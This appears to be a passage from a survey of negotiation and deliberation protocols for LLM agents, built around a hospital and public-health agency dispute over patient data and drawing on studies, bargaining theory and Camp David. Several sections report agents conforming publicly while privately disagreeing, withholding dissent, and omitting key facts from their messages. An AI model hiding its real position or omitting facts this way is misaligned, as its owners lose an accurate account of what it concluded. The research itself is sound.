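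Developers have since replaced the three main models in Sachdeva and van Nuenen's study, which, unlike most current models, did not reason privately before answering. Sachdeva and van Nuenen also ran each experiment only once. Their exact numbers are therefore a poor guide to current agents, but speaking order matters in newer work too. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) had one stronger model debate two copies of a weaker one on science and mathematics questions, using ten combinations of models. When the two sides started with different answers and the group settled on one of them, it chose the stronger model's answer in 79.8 per cent of cases if that model spoke first and 58.8 per cent if it spoke last. Prompting the stronger model to be less agreeable recovered about half of that loss. Speaking order made this 21-point difference even though the questions have correct answers,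 which gave the weaker models good reason to follow the stronger one.

### Did the values move as well?

If two agents start from different values and end with the same verdict, one of them may have been persuaded. Sachdeva and van Nuenen looked for signs of this in the agents' explanations. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash pick up to five values that each message relied on from a list of 48, which included personal autonomy and honest communication. To compare two messages, they divided the number of values the messages shared by the number of distinct values across both. Two messages with five values each score 0.25 if they share two and 0.43 if they share three.

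In debates that began with disagreement and ended in consensus, the average similarity rose from 0.27–0.35 to 0.42–0.45, depending on the pair. In debates that never reached consensus, it rose only to 0.27–0.31. So the models that agreed came to share about one more value in five.

This is weak evidence of persuasion. A model that changes its verdict has to write a new justification, and arguments for the same verdict tend to appeal to the same values, so the change in values may have followed the change in verdict instead of causing it. Claude and Gemini often took up GPT-4.1's appeals to personal liberty after changing their verdicts, and since GPT-4.1 rarely changed its own, most of the movement in those debates was toward GPT-4.1. The models also represented nobody, so no one lost anything when a model gave up its verdict. If the hospital's agent starts to write about "protecting the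 community", the hospital still doesn't know whether its patients will be asked for consent.

Agents may also reach agreement by leaving facts out. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) took 710 disputed cases from the same kind of forum, gave each agent some of the facts and a starting position, and checked which facts still appeared in the agents' messages. After three rounds in which every agent could read all the others' messages, groups running on GPT-4.1 mentioned 47 per cent of the facts that mattered most to the judgement, and groups running on Gemini 3 mentioned 77 per cent. An agent may remember a fact it no longer mentions, but a drafter working from the last round would not find it there. The final positions also stayed close to what the underlying model already tended to believe.

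Psychologists distinguish compliance, where a person agrees only in public, from acceptance, where the private view changes too. Language models show something similar, at least in what they write. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, YS (2026) had 20 agents discuss a policy that 16 of them privately opposed. Depending on the model, between 64 and 94 per cent of the opponents' public statements were neutral or supportive, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.7 near the top of that range. The prompts said that the opponents wanted to fit in and believed they were in the minority. Without those two details, the range was still 52 to 92 per cent. YS classified the statements with a simple keyword count, and the results differed from human readers' judgments in 18 per cent of cases.

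*Silent Dissent* (2026) examines the numerical activity inside the model and describes agents that adopted the majority's answer while that activity still represented the premise behind their original one. The study sensibly treats this as a stored premise rather than a belief, but the finding suggests that an agent may change its answer without losing the argument for the old one.

### Artificial consensus in policy simulations

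In *Preserving Disagreement*, Sela (2026) studied artificial consensus in a setting closer to the hospital's, where agents have different values by design. Three agents each argued for a different policy option by writing position papers, criticising the other options and defending their own. Seven evaluators then read the whole debate and ranked the options, each from an assigned perspective such as security, performance or simplicity. The evaluators never saw each other's answers.

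Sela names two causes of artificial consensus. One is shared bias, where agents running on the same model have similar leanings, whatever their prompts say, because they have the same training. The other is debate capture, where an agent finds the other side's arguments compelling and abandons its assigned view.

To test the first cause, Sela compared evaluators that all ran on one small model, Mistral-7B, with evaluators that each ran on a different model of similar size. It did 25 single-model runs and 35 mixed-model runs on each of two policy areas, child welfare and housing. Sela then measured how far the evaluators' first choices concentrated on one option. Agreement among all seven evaluators would score 100 per cent, and an even split would score zero.

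| Scenario | Concentration, one model | Concentration, different models | Average votes for the leading option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 70.9% | 46.1% | 5.6 of 7, then 4.5 of 7 |
| Housing | 46.0% | 22.9% | 4.5 of 7, then 3.4 of 7 |

Using different models removed about one vote from the leading option in each scenario. This changed the results in housing, where public housing won 23 of the 25 single-model runs but 12 of the 35 mixed ones. Rent control won 15 of the mixed runs, deregulation won three, and five were tied. In child welfare, the same option won all 25 single-model runs and 32 of the 35 mixed ones. It offered families far more support than the alternatives, so some of that agreement may have been reasonable.

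More disagreement doesn't prove that the agents represented their values better. Three of the seven evaluators had the same security perspective but behaved quite differently when they ran on different models, so some of the added variety must have come from the models' own tendencies. Sela had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether each evaluator's reasoning followed from its assigned perspective. Among the pairs of perspectives that should conflict, the reasoning was sound on both sides in only 55 per cent of pairs in child welfare and 45 per cent in housing.

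Giving more weight to the evaluators with sounder reasoning reduced concentration from 46.1 to 40.8 per cent in child welfare, but raised it from 22.9 to 26.6 per cent in housing, where the two perspectives with the best scores both favoured deregulation. A protocol that rewards good reasoning can therefore favour the side with the better model, which could put the hospital at a disadvantage if it can afford only a cheap one.

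The evidence for debate capture is weaker. Sela rewrote the child welfare options to sound equally attractive, found the same concentration as before, and concluded that the debate was responsible. But every run included a debate, and a shared preference for the best-funded option would give the same result.

### Recording judgments before discussion

People have long used methods that keep the first speaker from deciding the outcome. *How to use the nominal group and Delphi techniques* (McMillan, King and Tully, 2016) describes the nominal group technique, in which participants write down their ideas in silence, present them in turn, clarify them together and vote. In the Delphi method, participants never meet. *Individuals vs. BARD* lists its main features as anonymity, repeated rounds with feedback on the others' answers, and a final step that combines the answers.

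Comparisons tend to favour Delphi over the nominal group technique. According to *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods*, several studies suggest that the nominal group technique is less accurate and less reliable, though quicker and better at stimulating new ideas. It also carries more risk of groupthink, since its members talk face to face. These findings concern the quality of judgements and forecasts, and don't show that either method settles a dispute over values. Members of a Delphi group can also converge by drifting towards the average answer they have just read.

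Having language models answer privately before a discussion doesn't eliminate conformity. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026) compared 500 human group chats about a logic puzzle with chats between small open-weight models. In both, every member answered alone before the discussion. The models still followed the majority more often than people did and settled on an answer earlier. They were also less likely to mention a choice that only one member had made. Several remedies, including revealing everyone's first answer at the start of the discussion, brought modest improvements.

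Revealing first answers looks more effective in *Phantom Consensus* (Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues, 2026). Four copies of a model each decided alone whether to approve, block or review a case, such as a request for health records. They then decided again after reading vague comments that hinted at the wrong answer. Accuracy fell for all nine models tested, from 78 to 61 per cent for Gemini 3.5 Flash and from 77 to 29 per cent for the small Qwen-2.5-7B. When each copy could also see what the others had decided alone, accuracy for these two models returned to 78 and 77 per cent.

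However, the copies had mostly been right the first time, so an agent that followed their majority would have recovered too. Disclosure may have led the agent to conform to a better majority instead of to misleading comments. A negotiation between the hospital and the agency has no majority to follow and no answer key to check against.

An early judgement also has little effect if the agent later keeps quiet about it. In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked agents for both a private and a public answer in every round. The more often agents publicly backed a majority they privately disagreed with, the less the discussion improved the group's answer. Telling agents to answer honestly helped. Models that reason before answering withheld dissent less, but their private answers moved to the majority's more often. Newer models may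 therefore be more likely to conform in private as well as in public, which would make artificial consensus harder to detect.

Sela also tried three versions of Delphi on the evaluators, and all failed. Evaluators who read everyone's criticisms moved to whichever option nobody had criticised. When they read criticism only from perspectives opposed to their own, a single counter-argument often made them switch. When they reread only their own reasoning, none changed its vote in ten runs. Sela concludes that models of this size either hold their position or give it up entirely, without weighing an objection and rejecting it. Larger models may do better, and developers can also train agents to reach agreement across values.

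For the hospital and the agency, a cautious rule would have each agent submit a sealed statement of what it needs and which points it can't give up. The software would release both statements at once, so neither agent would speak second. This adds one message per agent and works even if the agents then alternate offers. The hospital's agent could still give in later, but the hospital would have a record of its original concerns to compare with the deal before approving it.

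## Structured offers and the single shared draft

The hospital and the agency learn each other's needs from the sealed statements, but somebody still has to turn those needs into terms. The two agents can exchange offers, or a neutral party can write one draft for both to criticise. Language models can do either in ordinary prose, but then it is often unclear exactly what an agent has offered.

### Complete offers in a fixed format

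Suppose the hospital's agent writes, "We could probably manage daily counts if the agency is flexible on location." If the agency's agent replies "Agreed", nobody knows what the two have decided about storage or cost. A protocol can prevent this by requiring a complete offer beside the prose, written as a short, machine-readable record with a value for every issue.

In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), several parties negotiate over five issues with four options each. A proposal must pick one option for every issue, so there are 1,024 possible deals. The other parties vote to accept or reject the whole proposal. If it fails, nothing in it carries over to the next round, so an agent can offer a concession on one issue without being bound by it later.

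Offering packages also makes trades possible. *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines* (2011) contrasts package deals with procedures that settle each issue separately, either all at once or one after another. When the parties settle issues separately, neither can concede on one issue in return for a gain on another.

Software can check a structured offer before the other side sees it. Albayaydh and Zhao designed a program that sits between two agents and returns any message that breaks the rules, such as an offer that refers to a deadline that has passed. An acceptance must name the offer it accepts. The program also flags, but still delivers, an offer that is worse for its sender than the sender's previous one, since the agent may be confused or have conceded by accident. That warning would help a hospital whose agent has started to talk like an epidemiologist. But the program can't detect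 a misleading argument in a correctly formatted message.

The rules also need checking. One of Albayaydh and Zhao's published rules requires the two agents' claims in their latest offers to total no more than 100% of each issue. Read literally, this rule would block any counter-offer that still conflicted with the other agent's last offer, and so prevent most bargaining.

### Alternating offers

In the alternating-offers protocol, the agents take turns to propose a deal until one of them accepts. The earlier example of a shrinking grant had a fixed last round. In 1982, the economist Ariel Rubinstein worked out what happens without one, if delay is costly to both sides. Each side has a discount factor, δ, which is the fraction of a deal's value that remains if the deal comes one round later. If both sides reason perfectly and know each other's discount factors, the side that makes the first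 offer receives this share:

share = (1 − δ₁ᵣ) / (1 − δₚδ₁ᵣ)

Here δₚ is the discount factor of the side that proposes first and δ₁ᵣ is that of the side that responds.

Suppose the hospital has a discount factor of 0.9, the agency has one of 0.8, and the hospital makes the first offer on how to divide a $100,000 grant. The hospital's share is 0.2 / 0.28 of the grant, or about $71,400, which leaves $28,600 for the agency. If the agency refused and made the next offer, it could get 0.1 / 0.28 of the grant, or about $35,700. But waiting a round would reduce the value of that to 80 per cent, or about $28,600, so the agency gains nothing by waiting and accepts at once. If the agency had gone first, the hospital would have received about $64,300. The hospital does well mainly because it is more patient, and going first adds about $7,100.

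The prediction can fail when one side misjudges how patient the other is or how much the other values a deal. If it offers too little, the other side refuses, and the delay leaves both worse off. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in a more complicated version of the game. A buyer and a seller took turns proposing a quantity and a payment for up to ten rounds. Both knew the two discount factors, but only the buyer knew whether demand for the product was high or low.

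The models took 2.98 rounds on average to agree, whereas perfectly rational agents would in theory have taken 1.25. They reached a deal in 98.9 per cent of negotiations and captured 95.4 per cent of the possible value, but only about 66 per cent once the penalty for delay was included. The strongest models took the most rounds and found the best deals, so some of the delay was useful searching. Whether it was worthwhile depends on how much value is lost with each extra round, which may be little when two language models can exchange offers in seconds.

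### Concessions required by rule

Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin described a stricter procedure, the monotonic concession protocol, in their 1994 book *Rules of Encounter*. Both sides make complete proposals at the same time. If either side finds the other's proposal at least as good as its own, they have a deal. Otherwise, in the next round, each side either concedes by proposing something better for the other side than its last proposal, or holds by repeating that proposal. Neither side can take back a concession, and if both hold in the same round, the talks end without a deal.

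Suppose the hospital asks for $80,000 of the grant and the agency asks for $70,000. Under a rule devised by the economist Frederik Zeuthen, the side that would lose the smaller fraction of its own demand by accepting the other's proposal should concede. The hospital would get $30,000 instead of $80,000, a loss of 62.5 per cent. The agency would get $20,000 instead of $70,000, a loss of about 71 per cent. The hospital should therefore concede. If it lowers its demand to $69,000, the agency should concede next. If they continue this way, they end up close to an even split.

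The protocol can fail over a small difference. If the two sides are $1,000 apart and each expects the other to move, both hold and they lose the whole grant. When the negotiation covers several issues, an agent may not know whether its new proposal counts as a concession. The hospital might offer more frequent reports with less detail about location, which the agency might consider worse. The protocol also treats every hold alike, even if the hospital's agent holds because its board has forbidden it to concede more.

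Albayaydh and Zhao's rules treat concessions almost the opposite way, forbidding an agent to make its offer worse for itself twice in a row without giving a reason. A designer who mainly fears impasse might require concessions, but one who fears artificial consensus would do better to make agents justify them.

### Tests of structured offers with language models

Albayaydh and Zhao compared free conversation with their fixed format on the task described earlier, in which two agents divide two goods that they value differently. They ran 30 negotiations under each set of rules with each of two models. The table shows the share of the best possible joint score that the agents achieved when they reached a deal, and how much that share varied.

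| Model | Rules | Agreed | Share of best joint score | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free conversation | 90% (about 97% after correction) | 75.3% | 10.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed format | 100% | 75.8% | 15.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed format and checking | 100% | 78.2% | 8.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free conversation | 93.3% | 76.1% | 9.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Fixed format | 100% | 83.5% | 6.6 |
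| Llama 4 Scout | Fixed format and checking | 100% | 82.8% | 5.8 |

Agreement improved by one negotiation for the first model and two for the second. The first model's corrected rate comes from the review of failures described earlier. Albayaydh and Zhao report no such review for the second model, so its two failures may also include deals the software missed. The format's clearest benefit may be that everyone can tell when the agents have agreed.

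The quality of the deals is less impressive. In the basic version of the task, splitting everything evenly gives 75 per cent of the best joint score, and Llama 3.1 hardly beat that with or without the format. Llama 4 Scout found better trades with the format. Adding checks to the format made the results more consistent but had little effect on the average.

In the sealed-bid auction mentioned earlier, Llama 4 Scout's winning bid was truthful in all 30 trials and Llama 3.1's in only one. But the winner pays the second-highest bid, so an inaccurate bid might not change the result. Llama 3.1 bid between 75 and 100 for an item worth 90 to it, and the next bidder valued the item at 65. If that bidder bid truthfully, Llama 3.1 would have won at the same price with any bid in that range. With closer competition, its inaccurate bids might have changed the result.

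Structured offers were not enough for a harder task, in which three agents had to divide five jobs among themselves. To succeed, all three had to settle on exactly the same assignment within six rounds. Only one of 24 trials succeeded. A programming error gave the agents the strict format even in the trials meant to be unstructured, and the researchers ran out of computing quota before they could run the other conditions. They suspect the task was too hard for such a small model, but they kept no transcripts that would confirm it.

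Liang and Xu's agents normally sent prose together with a structured offer, but in 2,160 further negotiations the researchers removed the prose. Agreement fell from 98.9 to 96.4 per cent, the share of possible value captured fell from 95.4 to 92.8 per cent, and talks took slightly longer. Stronger models still found better deals, and models from the same company still tended to favour the same side. Most of the bargaining therefore seems to happen through the structured offers, although the prose helps a little.

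For some models, removing free text changed each side's share of the value. When GPT-5-mini played both sides, the buyer's share rose from 41.9 to 51.3 per cent. A ban on free text can therefore favour one side, so the hospital and the agency would need to test it with their own models.

In the study, the weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, although they were instructed to refuse such offers. The rate was 0.6 per cent for mid-tier models and zero for the strongest. A program could catch these contracts by calculating each side's profit before letting an agent accept, which the results suggest would be more useful than checking the format. The hospital has no profit figure to check, but its software could at least block a deal that contradicts the hospital's sealed statement.

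### How a single text works

A structured offer still belongs to the side that made it, so accepting it can feel like giving in. The single negotiating text avoids this. According to Simmons, in *A History of Roger Fisher's Single Negotiating Text*, the method was the work of Fisher, the negotiation scholar who wrote *Getting to Yes* with William Ury. It has five steps:

1. The mediator asks each side what it needs and why, without asking for an offer.
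2. The mediator writes a rough draft that neither side has proposed or accepted.
3. Each side says what is wrong with the draft, but doesn't write a rival version or accept any part of it.
4. The mediator revises the draft and asks for criticism again, until further changes no longer seem to help.
5. The mediator presents the final text, and each side answers yes or no to the whole of it.

This can uncover a trade. Suppose the hospital and the agency won't trade on consent but have four other issues left that they are willing to trade. Each side privately divides 100 points among those four. Meeting halfway on an issue gives each side half of its points for that issue.

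| Issue | Hospital's preference | Agency's preference |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of reports | Weekly (10 points) | Daily (40 points) |
| Location | Whole city (40 points) | Postcode (10 points) |
| Storage of data | 30 days (30 points) | One year (20 points) |
| Cost of the data link | Agency pays (20 points) | Hospital pays (30 points) |

If the two agents exchange positions, each starts by asking for everything it wants. They may then meet halfway on every issue, which looks fair and gives each side 50 points, but neither learns that the other cares little about some of the issues.

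The mediator could start by presenting the same halfway deal as a draft. The hospital's agent objects that location details could identify patients, and says nothing about frequency. The agency's agent objects that two reports a week are too slow for early warning and that it has no budget for the link. The mediator writes a second draft with daily reports for the whole city, six months of storage and the hospital paying for the link. Under this draft, the hospital scores 55 points and the agency 80.

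The hospital's agent then objects to the storage period. Reducing it to 30 days lowers the agency's score by 10 points and raises the hospital's by 15, so both now have 70. Both sides do better than at the halfway point, and the mediator has never seen a score. But the agency preferred the second draft, and the procedure doesn't prove that the third is fairer, so the mediator's judgement still affects who gains.

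Two agents could also reach this deal by making offers if each gave up its least important issue first. But the first to concede reveals what it cares little about, and the other may take the concession and offer nothing in return. Llama 3.1's results in free conversation were close to those of an even split, which suggests that at least some models tend to miss such trades.

### Camp David

The best-known use of the method was at Camp David, where US President Jimmy Carter met the leaders of Egypt and Israel from 5 to 17 September 1978. The American team wrote the drafts, and both sides criticised them. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the summit mentions multiple annotated drafts of the two agreements, and Fisher and Ury put the total at about 23.

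Egypt wanted the whole of the Sinai Peninsula back, and Israel, which had occupied it since 1967, wanted to keep part of it. Any border dividing the Sinai would have left one side dissatisfied. But Egypt cared most about sovereignty and Israel about security, so Egypt could recover all of the land if it kept its tanks away from the border. The two countries signed a peace treaty in 1979, and it has lasted.

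Camp David is weak evidence that the drafting method works on its own, because Carter could also offer American aid and pressure both leaders. The method also didn't work for everything on the agenda. Quandt (2016), who had served on Carter's National Security Council staff, writes that the accords resolved only the dispute between Egypt and Israel, and that their plan for Palestinian self-government in the West Bank and Gaza remained "a dead letter". No Palestinian representatives were at the summit to criticise the drafts. Similarly, a text that suits the hospital and the agency may not suit the patients.

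### A simulated mediator and 100 linked clauses

The points in the hospital example simply add up, but in many contracts the value of one clause depends on another. Daily reports, for instance, may be little work for the hospital only if the agency also accepts an automatic data link. In *Negotiating Complex Contracts*, Klein, Faratin and colleagues (2003) simulated a mediator working on such a contract with 100 clauses, each either in or out, which gives about 10³⁰ possible contracts. Every pair of clauses had a random positive or negative value for each of two agents, which were simple programs, not language models.

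The mediator began with a random contract. It then changed one clause at a time, and each agent voted on the result. If both accepted, the new version became the draft. If not, the mediator went back to the last version they had both accepted and tried another change.

A strict agent accepted only changes that improved its own score. A flexible agent also accepted some changes that lowered its score early on, in case they led to something better. It accepted a loss of ΔU points with probability e^(−ΔU/T), where T started high and gradually fell. A loss of 2 points, for example, has a 61 per cent chance of acceptance when T is 4 and a 2 per cent chance when T is 0.5.

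| Agents and mediator | Agent 1's score | Agent 2's score | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents strict | 73% | 74% | 86% |
| Agent 1 strict, agent 2 flexible | 99% | 51% | 86% |
| Both agents flexible | 84% | 84% | 98% |
| Flexible mediator, both agents honest | 84% | 84% | 99% |
| Flexible mediator, agent 1 exaggerates | 93% | 66% | 93% |
| Flexible mediator with a limit, both honest | 84% | 84% | 98% |
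| Flexible mediator with a limit, agent 1 exaggerates | 78% | 81% | 92% |

All scores are percentages of the best possible result. Two strict agents soon got stuck because few single changes helped both. Two flexible agents did much better. But each agent did better by being strict, whatever its partner did, so two self-interested agents would both be strict and get the poor result.

Klein and colleagues solved this by making the mediator flexible instead. It sometimes kept developing a draft that an agent had rejected, so the agents could stay strict without getting stuck. The agents also labelled each vote strong or weak, and a strong acceptance could outweigh a weak rejection. This raised the joint score to 99 per cent, but it rewarded agents that labelled every vote strong.

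In the final version, an agent could override the other's objections at most three more times than it had been overridden itself. An agent that exaggerated wasted its overrides on minor clauses and did slightly worse than an honest one. Limiting the number of strong votes did not work, because an agent could save them all for the end.

LLM agents could exaggerate in the same way by calling every objection vital. A similar limit might help, but no one appears to have tested one on them. It would also be dangerous to let a mediator override an objection of principle just because the agent expressed it mildly. The flexible mediator is safe only if no draft binds anyone before the final vote and the agents can still refuse.

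Flexible agents were also slow, needing about 800 proposals for their scores to settle, compared with about 100 for strict ones. A language model could probably manage with far fewer, since it can read written criticism and change several clauses at once. *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (2025) describes another way to deal with linked issues. A mediator repeatedly questions the agents while it searches for joint gains, and doesn't need to know all their private preferences in advance.

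### The Habermas Machine

The most thorough test of a machine that drafts a shared text used groups of people. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) reports experiments with the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built at Google DeepMind. More than 5,000 people in the UK took part, usually in groups of five, and discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

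Each member first wrote a private opinion. One language model used these opinions to write many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The program combined the predicted rankings as in an election. The members then ranked the leading statements themselves and privately criticised the winner. The program wrote new versions from their criticism, and the members voted again.

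Participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time. The mediators were trained participants offered a bonus for success, not professionals, and this comparison had no round of criticism. The machine's statements were longer, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

Criticism improved the drafts. Participants chose the revised statement over the first one between 64 and 68 per cent of the time. People might prefer a later version just because they had worked on it, so the researchers had another set of groups write criticisms and then compare statements that used the criticisms with statements that did not. These groups preferred the statements that used them.

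The groups also became less divided. The larger side's lead over the smaller grew by about eight percentage points on average, and in one set of groups the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. The lead did not change when people only read and rated each other's opinions. In an exploratory analysis, groups converged similarly in the rounds where a human mediator's statement had won. This suggests the drafting procedure may matter more than whether a machine or a person does the drafting.

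Minority opinions carried weight in proportion to their numbers in the first statements (29 per cent) and slightly more in the revised ones (36 per cent). But members' own views still moved more often towards the majority, except on Brexit, where they did not move.

These groups only had to endorse a statement. Nobody had to carry out an agreement by paying for a data link or releasing a record, so members could accept a text that left the hardest choices open. The machine also didn't check facts. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes a more basic objection by Volpe, who argued in 2025 that optimising for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation. Tessler and colleagues had already noted in 2024 that a group statement can describe a range of opinions rather than a single view.

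A follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), points out that the simulated election contributed most to the success of the statements. A designer could also change the election's voting rule to give minorities more weight. A vote would be of little use to two parties such as the hospital and the agency, because neither can outvote the other.

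### Shared drafts between LLM agents

It is less clear whether a shared draft would work when LLM agents replace the people. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) analysed 1,980 discussions in which five LLM agents debated topics from real citizens' assemblies. The agents were as respectful as people and justified their views equally well, but they started with only about a third of the diversity of opinion found in human groups. Discussion pushed their views further apart, whereas it usually brings people's views closer together. These agents had no mediator or shared draft, so the results don't show that the method would fail, but they suggest that a text acceptable to five similar agents may not have resolved much disagreement.

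A system described in *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) comes closer to the single text. After the parties state their claims, an LLM mediator drafts a proposal that lists the disputed points, the legal basis and a solution. The parties discuss it over several turns, and the mediator writes the final version. But the parties may also propose alternatives, so the procedure mixes a shared draft with ordinary bargaining.

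The nearest test is *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026), a public website where AI agents take part in discussions for absent users. Each agent interviews its user, writes an opinion and ranks possible group statements, and it can also write statements of its own. The researchers compared this method with nine other ways of producing a statement, using the same opinions from ten discussions. Two language models judged how well each statement represented the agents and how easily a policymaker could act on it.

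The website's own method came first for representation but scored only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for practical use. A single model that read all the opinions and had instructions to be specific produced statements that scored 3.9 and 2.9. Low and colleagues conclude that a single statement can't fully achieve both representation and practical use. A statement that the hospital and the agency value both privacy and early warning would probably satisfy both agents, but the laboratory still wouldn't know what to send.

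However, the two judges disagreed about how serious this conflict is. Each compared the statements with those of a model given more general instructions. GPT-5.4 mini favoured the specific statement in only 26 per cent of the clear comparisons. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured it in 87 per cent, almost as often as it favoured the website's own method (93 per cent). By Claude's judgement, a specific draft can still represent the agents well. The users did not judge the statements.

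The opinions behind the drafts were also a problem, because agents that wrote from a stored profile produced more similar opinions than agents that had just interviewed their users about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. A mediator can't find a trade between interests that the agents never mention, so asking each side what it needs, the first step of the single text, may matter more for LLM agents than for people.

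None of these studies compares a shared draft with an exchange of offers while keeping the LLM agents and their goals the same. Albayaydh and Zhao's two-good task would suit such a test, because the best trade is known and an even split is easy to recognise.

When agents act for absent owners, an owner's silence may only mean that nobody has read the final text. *Habermolt* lets users correct what an agent has written for them, but only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the website had ever corrected an opinion. The hospital and the agency should therefore have to approve the final text explicitly.

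## Disputes over values rather than shares

The hospital and the agency could make trade-offs among frequency, location, storage and cost because they had left consent out of the negotiation. If the hospital won't release identifiable records without consent in exchange for anything, offering it a deal on consent may make the dispute worse.

### Preferences with a price and absolute priorities

Suppose the hospital dislikes releasing records only because each one costs it $50 in staff time. The agency can compensate it with money. If the agency offers $60 a record, both sides gain, and if it offers $40, they can haggle.

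Now suppose consent has absolute priority. The hospital compares two deals by counting the records each would release without consent, and looks at the money only if the counts are equal. A deal that releases none and costs the hospital $100,000 therefore beats a deal that releases one and pays it $10 million. Compromising by releasing half the records doesn't help, because that also breaks the rule.

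*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) assigns a party a utility of minus infinity for any deal that crosses one of its "deal breakers". When no possible deal is better for both sides than having none, the right move is to walk away. One of the paper's exercises, a site purchase in which a requirement outranks the price, has this structure. The study included it in the screening that cut 326 candidate models to 13, because a model that always makes a deal would fail it.

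An absolute priority doesn't always prevent agreement, because it may forbid less than it first seems to. Atran and Axelrod (2008), in *Reframing Sacred Values*, look for settlements by restating what is at stake in a principle, without asking anyone to abandon it. The hospital and the agency could try limits of three kinds:

- **Scope:** the agency gets daily counts, and when they jump, hospital staff phone the patients and ask whether they may share their records.
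- **Purpose:** the agency may use a record only to trace the source of an outbreak.
- **Duration:** the agency deletes each record after 30 days.

If the hospital's principle is that no identifiable record leaves without consent, only the limit on scope satisfies it. If the principle is that nobody may use a record against a patient's interests, the limits on purpose and duration might be enough. The agency's principle should be examined the same way, since early warning may require speed but not patients' names. Each agent should therefore specify in its sealed statement exactly what its principle forbids.

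### Taboo and tragic trade-offs

In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) define a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as infinitely important, so that even comparing it with ordinary goods is wrong. They call exchanging a sacred value for money a taboo trade-off and choosing between two sacred values a tragic trade-off.

In one experiment, 228 people read about a hospital director who had to decide whether to save Johnny, a five-year-old who needed a liver transplant. In the taboo version, the alternative was to spend $1 million on equipment and salaries. In the tragic version, it was to save another boy. The director decided either quickly and easily or after long thought. The table shows the readers' average outrage on a scale from 1 to 7.

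| The director's choice | Quick decision | Slow decision |
|---|---|---|
| Johnny's life or $1 million for the hospital | 3.23 | 4.48 |
| Johnny's life or another boy's | 4.37 | 3.18 |

Readers judged the director more harshly for taking a long time to decide when the choice was between Johnny's life and money, but less harshly when it was between Johnny's life and another person's. In the money version, which was the taboo one, a slow decision outraged readers more than a quick one even when the director saved Johnny (3.43 compared with 1.51).

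Communities disagree about which trades are taboo. In another experiment, Tetlock and colleagues recruited 127 students from political groups and asked them about buying and selling things such as votes, body organs and adoption rights. These trades caused much more outrage (4.48 against 2.68) than routine ones such as paying a cleaner, but they hardly bothered the libertarians. The socialists objected even to some of the routine trades. A designer therefore can't write one list of things that no agent may offer to buy.

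The dispute between the hospital and the agency is closer to a tragic trade-off, because it sets patients' privacy against other people's lives. If the agency offers money for the records, it turns the dispute into a taboo trade-off. The agency would probably do better to talk about the lives at risk and give the hospital time to think. However, Tetlock and colleagues measured how observers judged a decision, and negotiators may respond differently to an offer. They also point out that people who call a value infinitely important don't always act that way.

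### Payments and symbolic concessions

Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, tested offers of this kind in a survey of 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Everyone opposed compromise on the issues in question, and some also said that no benefit to their people could justify it. This second group, whom the researchers call moral absolutists, made up 46 per cent of the settlers, 54 per cent of the students and about four in five of the refugees.

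Each participant read a hypothetical peace deal in one of three versions, assigned at random. In one set for the settlers, the basic deal had Israel give up 99 per cent of the West Bank and admit no Palestinian refugees. The second version added $1 billion a year from the United States for 100 years. In place of the money, the third had the Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them. This concession was symbolic, because the basic deal already kept the refugees out.

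The added incentive made the deal more acceptable to people who were not absolutists, but it made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violent opposition. The backlash also occurred when the incentive was a life free from war and terrorism, so it wasn't only about money.

Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists. Among settlers, the odds of strong support for violence fell to a quarter of their level under the basic deal. For example, if 20 per cent strongly supported violence under the basic deal, about 6 per cent would do so with the concession. The odds of intense anger among students roughly halved, as did the odds that refugees would report joy at hearing of a suicide attack. The concessions didn't make people more confident that the deal would work, so better prospects for peace can't easily explain the change.

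These participants were reacting to a deal on paper, not bargaining with an opponent. Still, the results are a reason to be wary of the usual remedy for a stalled negotiation, which is to add something to the offer. The agency might achieve more by giving up a principle of its own, such as its claim that an emergency entitles it to any record it wants. This concession should probably come from the agency's director, whom the hospital would have more reason to believe than an LLM agent that can write a moving apology without giving anything up.

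### The same negotiation for different reasons

Real value conflicts usually differ from conflicts of interest in many ways. *Activating an Integrative Mindset Improves the Subjective Outcomes of Value-Driven Conflicts* (Schuster, Harinck and Trötschel, 2022) isolated the effect of values by giving people the same task but different reasons for caring about it. Each of the 253 participants played the manager of a travel company that had to agree with another company on four hotel sites out of 12. Half read that their company was committed to sustainable travel, and half read that its customers wanted nightlife. The other company was a program that always began by demanding the opposite of what the participant wanted.

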